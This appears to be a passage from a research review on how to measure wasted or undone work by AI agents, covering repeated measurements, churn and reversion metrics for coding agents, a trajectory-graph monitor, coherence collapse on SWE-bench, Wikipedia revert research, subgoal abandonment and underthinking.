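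DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates in its 60 measurements on GB1. *DeLoop*'s rule for repeated calls would flag very few of these repeats, because almost every one returns a slightly different number and so counts as informative.

Noise explains only part of the re-testing. When Karim and Keon removed the noise without telling the models, roughly half to nearly all of the three heavy re-testers' measurements were still repeats. In a separate one-round test, Karim and Keon told the models that the readings were exact, but Opus 4.7 still used 24% of its choices on repeats, Gemini 2.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek V3.1 56%. With noisy readings, these shares rose to between 62% and 95%, so the models did respond to noise, but they repeated too many measurements even without it.

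Several other explanations for the re-testing fit the results poorly. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the models could see every earlier result, and adding a running summary with each candidate's average changed their re-testing by at most five percentage points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference. The environment rejects orders for candidates that don't work, and a rejection can use up a measurement, which could discourage trying new candidates. But even when rejections didn't use up measurements, the three models still used about three quarters or more of their measurements on repeats.

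A list of ten untried candidates had a much larger effect. On the grid, it cut re-testing by 18 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31 for DeepSeek V3.1. On GB1, it raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. Karim and Keon conclude that these models repeat measurements because they run short of new candidates worth trying.

This may also explain why some memory aids work and others don't. Adding a ledger of past actions did not reduce looping in *DeLoop*, and Wellocate's summary of past readings did little to reduce re-testing. The record that helped in Park and colleagues' maze listed what the agent had done, but also which cells it could still explore and which tasks were ready. The agents received the whole record at once, so the experiment can't show which part helped, but the Wellocate results suggest it was the list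 of remaining options.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had plenty of candidates but needed to check them more often. Karim and Keon replayed its runs on the grid and used the last round to re-test its top three candidates, which recovered only about 23% of what it had lost by choosing the wrong one. By the last round, it had dozens of candidates it had measured only once, and four measurements were enough to check only a few of them.

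### Applying a budget to real work

When researchers know the whole graph, they can use a budget for retracing to separate much of the waste from useful exploration. Like the other counts, it doesn't identify why the agent retraced its steps. An agent that walks *u*-*v*-*u*-*v*-*u* gets a stale score of 3 whether it forgot where it had been, planned badly, chose at random or kept changing its preference. In the maze and in Wellocate, changing what the agent could see and then counting again pointed to a cause.

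Most real tasks also have no known graph. If a researcher applied the stale score to a coding agent by treating each version of the files as a cell and each edit as a move, any edit that produced a new version would count as a progress event. In the basket run, adding the line reaches a new version, and removing it and adding it again is a single free return, so the stale score stays at 0. An agent could switch repeatedly between two designs without raising the score, as long as it changed a comment each time.

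The other test is whether a move gets closer to a sensible destination. Applying it requires measuring the distance to that destination, but nobody knows in advance how many edits separate a draft from a working program. The number of failing tests is a poor substitute for that distance, because a good repair may break several tests before it makes them pass.

Budgets for re-testing have a similar problem. Suppose a test always fails on broken code and also fails 20% of the time on correct code. If an agent initially thinks its code is equally likely to be broken or correct, one failure raises the probability that it is broken to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%. One repeat may well be worthwhile, but a tenth repeat almost certainly isn't. If the test instead failed on correct code 80% of the time, two failures would raise the probability to only 61%, and several more repeats could be sensible.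 A researcher who sees five identical test runs in a trajectory needs to know how unreliable the test is, and what the agent had reason to believe about it, before calling any of them wasted.

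## How is undone work in code counted?

Each edit creates a new version of a file, and researchers can compare these versions even if they don't know how far the agent is from a working program. They can work out how much text the agent wrote, how much of that text it later replaced, and whether the file ever returned to an earlier version.

### Churn, overwriting and exact reversion

Let *v*₀ be a file before the agent changes it, and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ the versions after each edit. The distance *d*(*x*, *y*) is the smallest number of lines that someone would have to replace, add or delete to turn *x* into *y*. Churn is the sum of the distances between neighbouring versions:

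*C* = *d*(*v*₀, *v*₁) + *d*(*v*₁, *v*₂) + … + *d*(*v*ₙ₋₁, *v*ₙ)

The net change, *N* = *d*(*v*₀, *v*ₙ), never exceeds the churn *C*. The fraction 1 − *N*/*C* is the share of the churn that the net change does not account for.

An edit overwrites earlier work if it removes or replaces lines that the agent itself put there. Exact reversion is a stricter idea, because the old text has to come back. Edit *i* is an exact reversion if

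*v*ᵢ = *v*ⱼ for some *j* < *i* − 1, and *v*ᵢ ≠ *v*ᵢ₋₁.

A program can test this by looking for matching checksums, which work like the hashes that *TIDE* uses for environment states.

Suppose an agent edits the same ten lines of a file four times. It replaces the original text *h*0 with *h*1, restores *h*0, restores *h*1 and then writes something new, *h*2. It has rewritten 40 lines for a net change of 10, so 75% of the churn doesn't appear in the net change. (Many comparison tools would double both line counts, because they treat a replaced line as one deletion and one addition.) The file's checksum matches an earlier one twice, when *h*0 comes back and when *h*1 comes back. The last edit overwrites *h*1 but produces no match, because it doesn't restore earlier text.

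Other histories of the same ten lines share some of these numbers:

| History | Churn | Net change | Overwriting edits | Exact reversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*0-*h*1-*h*0-*h*1-*h*2 | 40 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| *h*0-*h*1-*h*0-*h*1-*h*0 | 40 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| *h*0-*h*1-*h*2-*h*3-*h*4 | 40 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that writes four different drafts has the same churn and net change as one that twice returns to a draft it had rejected, but there is less reason to think that the first agent wavered. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes a program, TraceProbe, that labels each step of a trajectory by its observable effect. Readers of such labels need to know whether "reverted" means that the agent restored the old text or only that it removed the new text.

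Suppose the history with two reversions also includes tests. After the agent writes *h*1, a test of discounts fails, so the agent suspects its edit and restores *h*0. The same test fails again, so the edit was evidently not to blame. The agent restores *h*1, which at least stops the crash, and then writes *h*2 to fix the discounts as well. Both reversions now have a good reason, since together they check whether the edit caused the failure. But the file went through the same versions, so churn, net change, overwriting edits and exact reversions are all the same as before.

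A researcher could mark the reversions that follow a failed test, since the trajectory contains the test results. This would help identify reversions made for a good reason, but only roughly. Some agents will find a good reason to revert an edit just by rereading the code, and others will happen to revert an edit after an unrelated test failure.

### Rebuilding the versions

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) points out that trajectories list every tool call but not the contents of the repository after each one. The study therefore replays the agent's file-editing calls on the original files and tracks which step wrote each line. It discards any run whose replayed files don't match the patch the agent submitted. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, 96.7% of trajectories passed this check.

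The check applies only to the final state. If an agent changed a file with one shell command and reverted it with another, replaying the editing tool's calls would still produce the correct final file, but both changes would be missing from the history.

The study is mainly about unneeded edits, and it attributes each block of changed lines to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of them. This is a reasonable way to find where a surviving edit came from. For the ten lines above, though, it would identify only the step that wrote *h*2 and omit the three edits before it. Counting reversals requires keeping the whole series of edits.

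They also have to decide how much text to compare at once. If the agent adds a comment at the top of the file between writing *h*1 and restoring *h*0, the ten lines are back to their original state but the whole file's checksum is new. Comparing each function separately would catch this reversal, but also more trivial ones, such as an agent correcting its own typing error.

### Progress lost from a known fix

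Gupta and colleagues measure something closer to what a developer cares about, which is whether the agent gave up progress it had already made. At each point in a run, they compare the agent's changes so far with a set of patches that pass the tests. The distance *D* is 1 minus the share of the nearest patch that the agent has reproduced, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the agent's changes contain a whole verified fix. *M* is the lowest distance the agent has reached so far, and backtracking is the difference:

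*B* = *D* − *M*

In the history with two reversions, suppose that *h*1 contains half of a verified fix and *h*2 contains all of it.

| Version | *h*0 | *h*1 | *h*0 | *h*1 | *h*2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance *D* | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best so far *M* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Backtracking *B* | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring *h*0 loses half of the fix, and restoring *h*1 gets it back. A checksum does not distinguish between these two reversions, but this measure does. It also reflects how long the code is missing, because Gupta and colleagues average *B* across runs at each point between the start and the end. An agent that spends half of its run without the lost code adds much more to the average than one that restores it at the next step.

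If *h*1 contains nothing from any verified fix, *D* stays at 1 until the agent writes *h*2, and *B* is zero throughout. That seems fair to an agent that tries a bad idea and drops it. But an agent that switched between two bad ideas for a hundred steps would also have zero backtracking, even though it was clearly thrashing.

The measure also depends on the list of verified patches, which is finite because, as Gupta and colleagues note, nobody can list every correct solution. If an agent wrote a correct fix that looks unlike any on the list and then deleted it, the measure would record little backtracking. They compute these distances in an analysis of about 154,000 runs by 38 models, and report that backtracking patterns differ between model families even when their success rates are almost the same.

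### Reverted edits in 4,000 runs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest search for reverted edits in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. They paired two harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with each of four models: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Devstral-small and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the eight pairs attempted all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 4,000 runs.

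Liu and colleagues' method, Graphectory, turns each run into a graph. Each distinct action is a node, and arrows show the order in which the agent took them, so an agent that repeats itself produces an arrow back to an earlier node. The researchers read a sample of 15% of the graphs, half from resolved issues and half from unresolved ones, and listed nine patterns they considered inefficient. They then searched for these patterns automatically in all 4,000 graphs.

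Two of the patterns concern repeated work on the same code:

- An *edit reversion* is a successful edit that the agent later reverts.
- An *unresolved retry* is a series of failed edits to the same file with no later success.

In one unresolved run, SWE-agent with Devstral-small tried to replace text in `utils.py` 183 times, until it reached the spending limit of $2 per issue. Every edit failed, so the file never changed and the retries produced no churn or reversions, even though the agent was stuck. It kept trying to make an edit that its tool kept rejecting, which suggests persistence more than a change of plan.

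In Liu and colleagues' example of an edit reversion, by contrast, SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3 changed `transform.py` at step 14, saw a series of test failures at steps 15 and 16, and restored the original file at step 17. This is the same situation as in the invented history with failing tests. They class the reversion as an inefficiency, and in a sense it was, since the edit at step 14 achieved nothing. But it is very weak evidence of unstable preferences, because the agent had just learned that its edit might have broken something.

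Liu and colleagues divide a run into finding the bug, patching it and validating the patch, and they flag moves back to an earlier phase. If the last action before such a move failed, they attribute the move to poor reasoning or poor use of a tool. If it succeeded, they treat the move as a normal part of the work. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 edited some code, ran a test that showed the bug was still there, and went back to patching. By their rule, this move is a sign of inefficient reasoning, because a better edit would have made it unnecessary. Someone looking for unstable preferences would need almost the opposite rule, one that flags moves back after a success, since moves back after a failure are easy to explain.

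Runs that left the issue unresolved contained more of the inefficient patterns. Among the editing patterns, the difference was greatest for edit reversions and for edits that failed because the text to replace was not in the file. Part of this follows from the definitions. An agent that never successfully edits the file it needs to change can hardly resolve the issue, so unresolved retries will always be more common in failed runs. Edit reversions are not tied to failure by definition, but difficult issues could lead to more failed runs and also to more failed tests, and so more reversions.

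A more capable model can also be less efficient in some ways. Claude Sonnet 4 resolved more issues than the weaker models but had more inefficiencies in navigation, such as opening the same file repeatedly or viewing overlapping parts of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model explores and reasons at greater length, which helps with hard problems but wastes steps on others. Weaker models had more failed edits. A single inefficiency score would combine navigation problems with failed edits, and a developer who used it to choose a model might well pick the less capable one.

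The automatic search also flagged patterns during validation, when agents run and re-run tests, but on manual reading Liu and colleagues did not judge any of them inefficient. This fits what the counts of repeated calls showed about re-testing.

### Interrupting the agent

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that updates the graph as the agent works. It checks for repeated cycles of actions, long stretches in one phase, and departures from the planned order, such as submitting a patch without testing it. When it detects a cycle or a departure from the plan, it replaces the latest step in the agent's history with a message. For a cycle, the message is a request to summarise what is going wrong and "choose one decisive next step". When the agent has been in one phase too long, the monitor keeps the step and adds advice.

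To test this, they repeated each of 153 problematic SWE-agent runs three times without the monitor. They then ran the monitored agent on the 86 cases where the problem recurred in at least two of the three repeats.

| Model | Cases | Resolved without monitor | Resolved with monitor | Average steps without | Average steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
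| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The gains range from 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, but the groups are small. In all, the number of resolved issues rose from 9 to about 19.

The scoring also favoured the monitor. Without it, an issue counted as resolved only if the agent resolved it in all of the two or three runs where the problem had come back. Liu and colleagues describe no such requirement for the monitored agent. If an agent resolves an issue 35% of the time and the monitor makes no difference, it will succeed in both of two independent runs only about 12% of the time. These are almost exactly the two scores for DeepSeek-R1. Success in repeated runs is rarely independent, because some issues are easier than others, so the rule could explain a good part of the gain but probably not all of it.

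Repeating the runs was a sensible precaution, since many agents that get stuck once would do better on a second attempt without help. It also means the results apply only to persistent cases. The experiment doesn't show how the monitor would affect an agent that was making progress by a roundabout route.

Cycles of actions appeared in every selected run without the monitor and in fewer than one in ten with it. Some of that drop is automatic, because the monitor deletes the offending step from the record. Runs also got shorter, which is better evidence that the agents' behaviour changed, especially for Devstral-small, whose runs went from about 100 steps to 40.

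The experiment doesn't isolate reverted edits. The monitor reacts to repeated actions of any kind, and it also pushes agents to test their patches, which might raise the success rate without affecting cycles. Still, a short message was apparently enough to get many agents out of a cycle they had fallen into at least twice before. An agent that kept cycling because it preferred each version to the last would have had no obvious reason to stop when told to summarise the problem.

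### Correct code that agents destroyed

An agent can also undo its work without restoring anything, by writing the right code and then spoiling it. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses, on SWE-bench Verified and a second benchmark with several programming languages. They compared each run with the reference patch, the fix the software's developers had accepted, to find where failed runs went wrong. Many agents never opened the right file. But for the more capable models on SWE-bench Verified, most failures in the SWE-agent and OpenHands harnesses came after the agent had edited the right functions.

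They then looked more closely at 914 such failures, all from SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and sorted them with a series of rules. The rules use three numbers:

- the share of the lines deleted by the reference patch that also appear in the agent's intermediate edits;
- the share of the text added by the reference patch that the agent's intermediate edits reproduce;
- the number of edits the agent made to the files that the reference patch changes.

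If both shares exceed 50%, the run is "near-correct corrupted", meaning the agent came close to the reference patch and then lost or damaged that work. Runs with a smaller overlap go into other groups, such as incomplete fixes. Remaining runs with at least three edits are "confused thrashing". Kim and colleagues put 266 runs (29.1%) in the thrashing group and 97 (10.6%) in the near-correct group. They call the two groups together "coherence collapse", the largest category in their study.

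Kim and colleagues describe agents in the "confused thrashing" group as making three or more attempts, none of which survives in the final patch. But the sorting rule only requires three edits that don't much resemble the reference patch, and it doesn't check whether the agent reversed anything. An agent that worked steadily towards one wrong design, and whose three edits all survived, would fall into the same group as one that kept undoing its own edits.

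Some runs do fit the name. In one, GPT-5 had to correct how the web framework Django interprets two-digit years. It rewrote the code that needed fixing twice, with different logic each time, then tried two more edits that failed because the text they were meant to replace had changed. It then left the file and submitted a change to an unrelated one. The first rewrite was already wrong, so the agent didn't abandon a good solution. The failed edits show that it had lost track of what the file contained.

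A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures by hand, without seeing the rules' results. With the categories merged into three broad groups, the two sets of labels agreed in 90 cases. In the other ten, the researcher saw coherence collapse where the rules did not, so careless sorting probably did not inflate the total. Because the researcher used the same definitions, the agreement is evidence that people can apply them consistently, but it leaves open whether three unsuccessful edits should count as thrashing. When Kim and colleagues varied the thresholds slightly, coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56% of the failures.

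#### Longer runs

Only the thrashing group's share of failures grows with the length of the run, from 10.5% in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest. The near-correct group stays at about 10% to 11%. Kim and colleagues conclude that memory deteriorating over long runs can't fully explain coherence collapse.

The rise in thrashing is hard to interpret because an agent has more time to make three edits in a long run, so a rule that counts edits will pick out longer runs even if they are no different otherwise. Kim and colleagues add that thrashing may itself make the runs long.

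The steady rate of near-correct failures is more informative. Typically, only six steps separated the near-correct edit from the edit that spoiled it. The record of the earlier edit was probably still in the agent's context most of the time, so deleted history is unlikely to have caused most of these failures. The agents may still have used that record poorly.

#### Five lost fixes

Kim and colleagues checked the 97 near-correct runs by comparing the agents' edits with the reference patch block by block. In five runs the agent had written the reference patch exactly, apart from spacing, and in 25 it had come very close. Another 66 matched only in part, so it is less certain that the agent ever had a working fix to lose in those runs.

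The five exact matches are the best-supported finding. Kim and colleagues extracted the patches from the middle of the runs and ran the benchmark's full test suite on them. All five passed, which shows that each agent had solved the issue and then undid its own solution.

In one of these runs, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from adding a check on the length of a text field when the field has no maximum length. At turn 34 it wrote the correct condition. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same change again, this time by replacing a larger block of code, and broke the field by accidentally deleting a line that stored another of its settings. The agent had apparently failed to recognise that the job was done. It hadn't changed its preference, since it was after the same result both times.

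A nearly correct run can move away from a correct solution without reversing any earlier work. While working on the plotting library matplotlib, GPT-5 wrote an import line that matched part of the reference patch. Twenty-two turns later, it added a related change with one reference too many, and the tests failed. The import line was still there at the end, churn was low, and the code never returned to an earlier version.

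In cases like these, the harness could save any version that passes the tests and submit it if a later edit breaks the code. Kim and colleagues estimate that testing after every relevant edit could require 10 to 40 times as many test runs, so a real system would have to test only some of those edits. It would also need suitable tests, which developers often don't have until someone has fixed the bug.

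#### What the rules leave out

Kim and colleagues sorted only the 914 failed runs. Their sample therefore excludes any run in which an agent writes a good patch, spoils it and repairs it before the end, because that run resolves the issue. It also excludes the presumably many runs in which an agent makes three or more edits and succeeds. Without those runs, nobody can work out how much either pattern raises the risk of failure.

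The rules also need the reference patch, so a developer can't apply them to new work. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that the reference patch is a fair guide to where changes belong. Among 350 issues that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions in 93.7% of cases. This is weaker evidence about the text inside those functions, which the rules for near-correct edits depend on, because two correct fixes can differ a lot in their text. It also provides no direct evidence about the issues that no model solved.

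### How often do programmers go back?

*A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking* (Yoon and Myers, 2014) analysed 1,460 hours of detailed editing logs from 21 people. It followed the history of each part of the code's syntax tree, which divides a program into nested pieces such as functions and statements, and counted a case of backtracking each time a part returned to an earlier state. It found 15,095 cases, or 10.3 an hour.

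That is roughly one every six minutes. These programmers probably didn't change their minds about what they wanted that often, and a similar rate would be equally weak evidence that an agent had.

The rate doesn't apply to agents, though. The logs included changes as small as a single character, so typing a wrong letter and deleting it counted as a return to an earlier state. An agent usually submits a finished block of text, so such slips rarely appear in its trajectory. An hour of an agent's time is also hard to compare with an hour of a person's. A useful comparison would give people and agents the same tasks, ignore reversals below a certain size, and count the rest per hundred edits.

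Yoon and Myers also found that in 34% of cases, the programmer deleted or retyped the code by hand instead of using a command, so a researcher who searched only for undo commands would miss about a third of the total. In addition, 9.5% of cases were selective, so the ordinary undo command could not have produced them. For instance, a programmer might take back an early change and keep everything written since. A checksum of the whole file would usually miss a selective reversal, because the file is in a state it has never been in before. An agent that rewrites one function while keeping its changes to another creates the same problem.

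### Edit wars on Wikipedia

Researchers have counted reversions on Wikipedia for much longer, and they rely heavily on checksums. *Research:Revert*, a guide to their methods, calls an edit an "identity revert" if it makes an article exactly match a previous version. The software library mwreverts detects these edits. In an example from its documentation, four versions have the checksums aaa, bbb, aaa and ccc, and the library reports one reversion, in which the third version undoes the second and restores the first.

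By default, the program looks back only 15 versions, and some studies use as few as five. This limit misses few reversions on Wikipedia, because nearly all of them happen within 48 hours. The right limit for an agent is less obvious. An agent that returns to its first design after 30 edits may be abandoning a long detour, which is the kind of reversal a researcher would most want to detect.

Checksums catch most reversions on Wikipedia. *Research:Revert* cites a 2007 estimate of 94%, and a later method that compares the text itself found 12% more. These include cases where an editor restores an old version and changes something else before saving. Agents may do this more often than Wikipedia's editors, since an agent that backs out of one approach often starts the next in the same edit.

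Wikipedia's researchers also look at who reverts whom. One analysis cited in *Research:Revert* found that 9% of identity reverts undo the editor's own work and 11% belong to edit wars, in which editors keep undoing each other's changes. Most of the rest remove vandalism and mistakes. *Research:Revert* notes that in both self-reverts and edit wars, it is unclear whether the revert removed anything inappropriate. Other researchers used about five million identity reverts to build a measure of how controversial an article is.

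A single reversion shows that one editor thought one change was bad. When two editors restore their own versions again and again, they evidently disagree about what the article should be like, and neither is learning from the other's edits. Repeated alternation is probably more informative than a single reversion in an agent's history too, because the agent runs out of good reasons to switch back. The agent with the failing discount test went back to *h*0 to see whether the test would still fail, and back to *h*1 when it did. If the test is reliable, the agent now has the result for both versions, so that test can't justify a third reversal. Each reversal in a history such as *h*0-*h*1-*h*0-*h*1-*h*0-*h*1 would need new information to justify it.

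So a long alternation makes ordinary error correction a less likely explanation, but it helps much less to tell the other explanations apart. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that an agent that can't see its earlier edits may alternate forever, and an agent that picks between two versions at random will produce short alternations fairly often. Cyclic preferences among three or more versions would not look like alternation, since the agent would go through all of them before returning to the first.

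The comparison with edit wars is also imperfect because an edit war has at least two sides. Each editor's preferences may be stable even as the article goes back and forth. The same can happen in software when several agents share a codebase. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents separate requests from different developers. Some of the requests called for incompatible changes to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests in 62% of cases when it was given both. Two agents working at the same time without knowing about each other did so in 16%, and their combined code typically satisfied only one of the requests.

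If two such agents took turns on the same file, each could restore its own version whenever it found the other's. The file would alternate between *h*0 and *h*1, with the same churn and checksum matches as if one agent kept reversing its own edits. Anyone counting reversions in shared code therefore has to record which agent made each edit and on whose instructions.

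## When does dropping a subgoal show instability?

An agent can leave work unfinished without reversing anything. If it fixes one bug, starts on a second, then moves on and never returns to it, the file history contains no reversion to count. Before counting the second bug as abandoned, a researcher has to establish that fixing it was one of the agent's subgoals, which is often unclear from the trajectory.

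### Identifying the subgoals

Many agents write a plan or a to-do list before they start, which is the most direct evidence of what they set out to do. But agents also list things they never begin, work on things they never listed, and tick off items they haven't finished. If an agent rewrites its list halfway through and an item disappears, it may have dropped the item on purpose or left it out by accident. The number of dropped subgoals also depends on how finely the agent divides its work, since the same job could be listed as one item, "fix the basket", or as five separate edits.

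A benchmark's designers can instead set milestones in advance, so that every agent has the same list. But agents can reach the goal by routes that skip some of the milestones. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write milestones for tasks on websites and check which ones an agent reached. Of the runs that reached every milestone, 79% completed the task, but only 60% of successful runs reached every milestone. A researcher who counted each missed milestone as an abandoned subgoal would find abandonment in the other 40% of successful runs, although the checking model may have overlooked some milestones that the agent did reach. The share of milestones reached was more useful as a measure of progress. When one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run had the higher share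 about 84% of the time.

Researchers can also ask another model to read the trajectory and infer the agent's subgoal at each step. This works even when the agent writes no plan or takes an unexpected route. But the labelling model may infer a subgoal the agent never had, or describe one subgoal in two ways and so record a change that didn't happen. If an agent edits `pricing.py` and then reads the tax code, one model may label these as two subgoals and another as a single attempt to understand a failed test.

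### Choosing a window

Once the subgoals are known, a workable definition of abandonment is that the agent started on a subgoal, didn't finish it, did no more work on it for the next *w* steps, and learned nothing that gave it a reason to drop it.

The choice of *w* matters a great deal. Suppose an agent works on the shop's software for 60 steps and starts on five subgoals. It fixes the empty-basket crash without a break and interrupts its work on the other four:

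| Subgoal | Left after step | Returned at step | Steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the discount test | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| Update the documentation | 19 | 40 | 20 |
| Correct the tax rounding | 30 | Never | 30 |
| Tidy the log messages | 56 | Never | 4 |

With a window of 3 steps, four of the agent's five subgoals (80%) count as abandoned. The rate falls to 40% with a window of 10 steps, 20% with 25, and zero with 40. Counting only the subgoals the agent never returned to also gives 40%, but the two subgoals counted are not the same two as with the 10-step window.

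A short window mostly detects agents that alternate between subgoals, which can be a sensible way to work. A long window misses subgoals dropped near the end, because the run finishes before the window has passed. With a window of 25 steps, the run ends too soon to tell whether the agent abandoned the log messages, so it would be fairer to leave them out of the count and report one abandoned subgoal in four.

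The condition about evidence can change the result just as much. If the agent discovered at step 30 that another program calculates the tax, it had a good reason to drop the subgoal, and the rate with a 25-step window falls to zero.

### The distance between two plans

When an agent writes out a new plan, a researcher can compare it with the old one directly. The usual measure comes from automated planning. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, studied what a planner should do when the world turns out differently from what it expected, or when its goals change. The distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ is

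*D*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

where the first term is the number of actions in the old plan that are missing from the new one, and the second is the number of actions that are new. Repeated actions count separately.

Suppose an agent's remaining plan is to edit `pricing.py`, run the tests, update the documentation and hand in the work. After reading an error message, it changes the plan to edit `discounts.py`, run the tests, edit `pricing.py`, run the tests again and hand in the work. The new plan drops the documentation update and adds two actions, the edit to `discounts.py` and the extra test run, so the distance between the plans is 3. Only the documentation update could be an abandoned subgoal. An agent that added three useful checks and dropped nothing would also score 3.

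The comparison must cover only the unfinished part of the old plan. Otherwise, every action the agent has already completed will look like one it dropped. Rewording can also distort the comparison, because language models write plans in ordinary prose, whereas planning programs choose from a fixed list of actions. If "update the documentation" becomes "revise the manual", a program that matches text will record one missing action and one new one.

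Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, object that the distance ignores the order of the actions and the state they lead to. Editing a file and then testing it has a distance of zero from testing the file and then editing it, although the second plan leaves the edit untested. They instead find the longest series of actions that appears in both plans in the same order. Here that series contains only one action, so one action is missing and one is extra out of the four in both plans, a difference of 2/4 = 0.5. They average this with the difference between the expected final states. If both plans leave identical files, the state difference is 0, so the average is 0.25 and the "proximity" of the plans is 0.75.

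Neither measure provides much evidence about preferences. Fox and colleagues found that repairing the old plan kept more of it than replanning from scratch, and was more efficient. A planner that always starts from scratch may therefore have low plan stability even though its goals never change. Keeping most of a plan is still useful, particularly if a person has already checked it.

### Good ideas dropped early

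A missing action may have been a bad idea. A better sign of trouble is an agent that drops an approach that would have worked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, looked for this in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They call each line of attack on a problem a "thought". When a model found a correct thought and still gave a wrong answer, they treat everything after that thought as waste. For *N* wrong answers, the underthinking score is

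ξ = (1/*N*) Σ (1 − *F*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ),

where *T*ᵢ is the length of answer *i* in tokens and *F*ᵢ is the length up to the end of its first correct thought. In one answer of 7,681 tokens, the first correct thought ended after 411, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946. If an answer contains no correct thought, its score is zero, because the model had nothing good to abandon.

Other models do the labelling. One splits the response into thoughts wherever the reasoning changes direction, often at words like "alternatively". Two more each receive a thought and the problem's correct answer, and the thought counts as correct if either model gives full confidence that it leads to that answer. This procedure was right about 82% of the time on 90 test cases.

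Wang, Liu and colleagues report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one correct thought, but the judges also accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts as correct. If the judges' mistakes were independent, an answer with six incorrect thoughts would have a 1 − 0.818⁶ = 70% chance of containing at least one that they accepted, and the answer in the example had 25 thoughts. The mistakes are probably not independent, since some problems are harder to judge than others, but they could still account for a good part of the finding.

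The score also doesn't show whether a model abandoned a thought permanently. A model that left a correct thought, returned to it and made an arithmetic error would get the same score as one that never returned. And because the score covers only wrong answers, it compares models on different problems. On the hardest problems in MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 had a worse underthinking score than the weaker QwQ-32B-Preview (65.4% against 58.2%). It scored much better than QwQ on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition (37.0% against 65.0%), but judging by its accuracy, that result is based on only eight wrong answers.

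An experiment with QwQ-32B-Preview provides better evidence that some switches do harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues made the model less likely to produce words that introduce a new thought, and its accuracy improved without further training. The task was the same either way, so the result suggests poor judgement about when to switch and can be explained without a change in the model's goal.

*SmartSwitch* (2025), which follows up this work, treats changing direction as harmful only when it is hasty and frequent, and sets its threshold for underthinking at 100 tokens. A fixed threshold has the same weakness as the window above, since a thought that reaches a contradiction after 80 tokens should end there.

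### When is it right to quit?

A researcher needs to know the value of continuing with a subgoal to judge whether an agent dropped it too early. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) uses a game in which this value can be calculated. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each net can hold only one kind of animal. Each turn offers some number of each kind. Accepting the same kind as before adds to the net, while accepting another kind empties the net and restarts it with the new animals. A full net earns a point. The numbers offered drift over time and sometimes jump, so a goal that looked good at the start may become a poor one.

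Suppose a player has 30 crabs in a net that holds 60 animals, and the current offers are 3 crabs or 15 octopuses. If the offers stay the same, finishing the crabs will take ten turns, while starting again with octopuses will take four, so the player should throw away the 30 crabs. If the offer were 10 crabs instead of 3, finishing would take three turns and the player should carry on. The crabs already in the net matter only because they shorten the remaining work. Carrying on because of the effort already spent is the sunk cost fallacy.

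Real offers change, so Molinaro and colleagues calculate the value of abandoning the current goal with a tree search, which works through possible sequences of later choices. They then find each player's *indifference point*, the value at which the player is equally likely to stay or leave. This point is zero for an optimal player, positive for one that persists too long, and negative for one that switches too early.

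| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when leaving a poor goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

People and most of the models persisted too long. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern, with no significant difference on any of the three measures, although Molinaro and colleagues note that it may have been trained on the public data from the original human experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too rarely to have an indifference point. It left its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. By a simple count of abandoned goals, it would be the most stable player in the study, even though it filled fewer nets than people did.

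Centaur, which its developers trained on psychology experiments to imitate people, is the only model that gave up on goals too early. It filled about half as many nets as people did. Its switching may have little to do with preferences. A player that picked one of the three animals at random every turn would leave its current goal two thirds of the time, whatever the offers were, so random choices can look like giving up too easily. Centaur also often gave answers that weren't among the options, and the researchers had to sample again.

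Another experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Players chose which of six potions to brew and tried to work out the recipe. Centaur chose the same potion as on the previous turn 35% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99% of the time at a temperature of 0, so most of its switching in that game came from random draws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched too little, repeating its previous choice 93% of the time even though it brewed the potion correctly in only 7% of its attempts.

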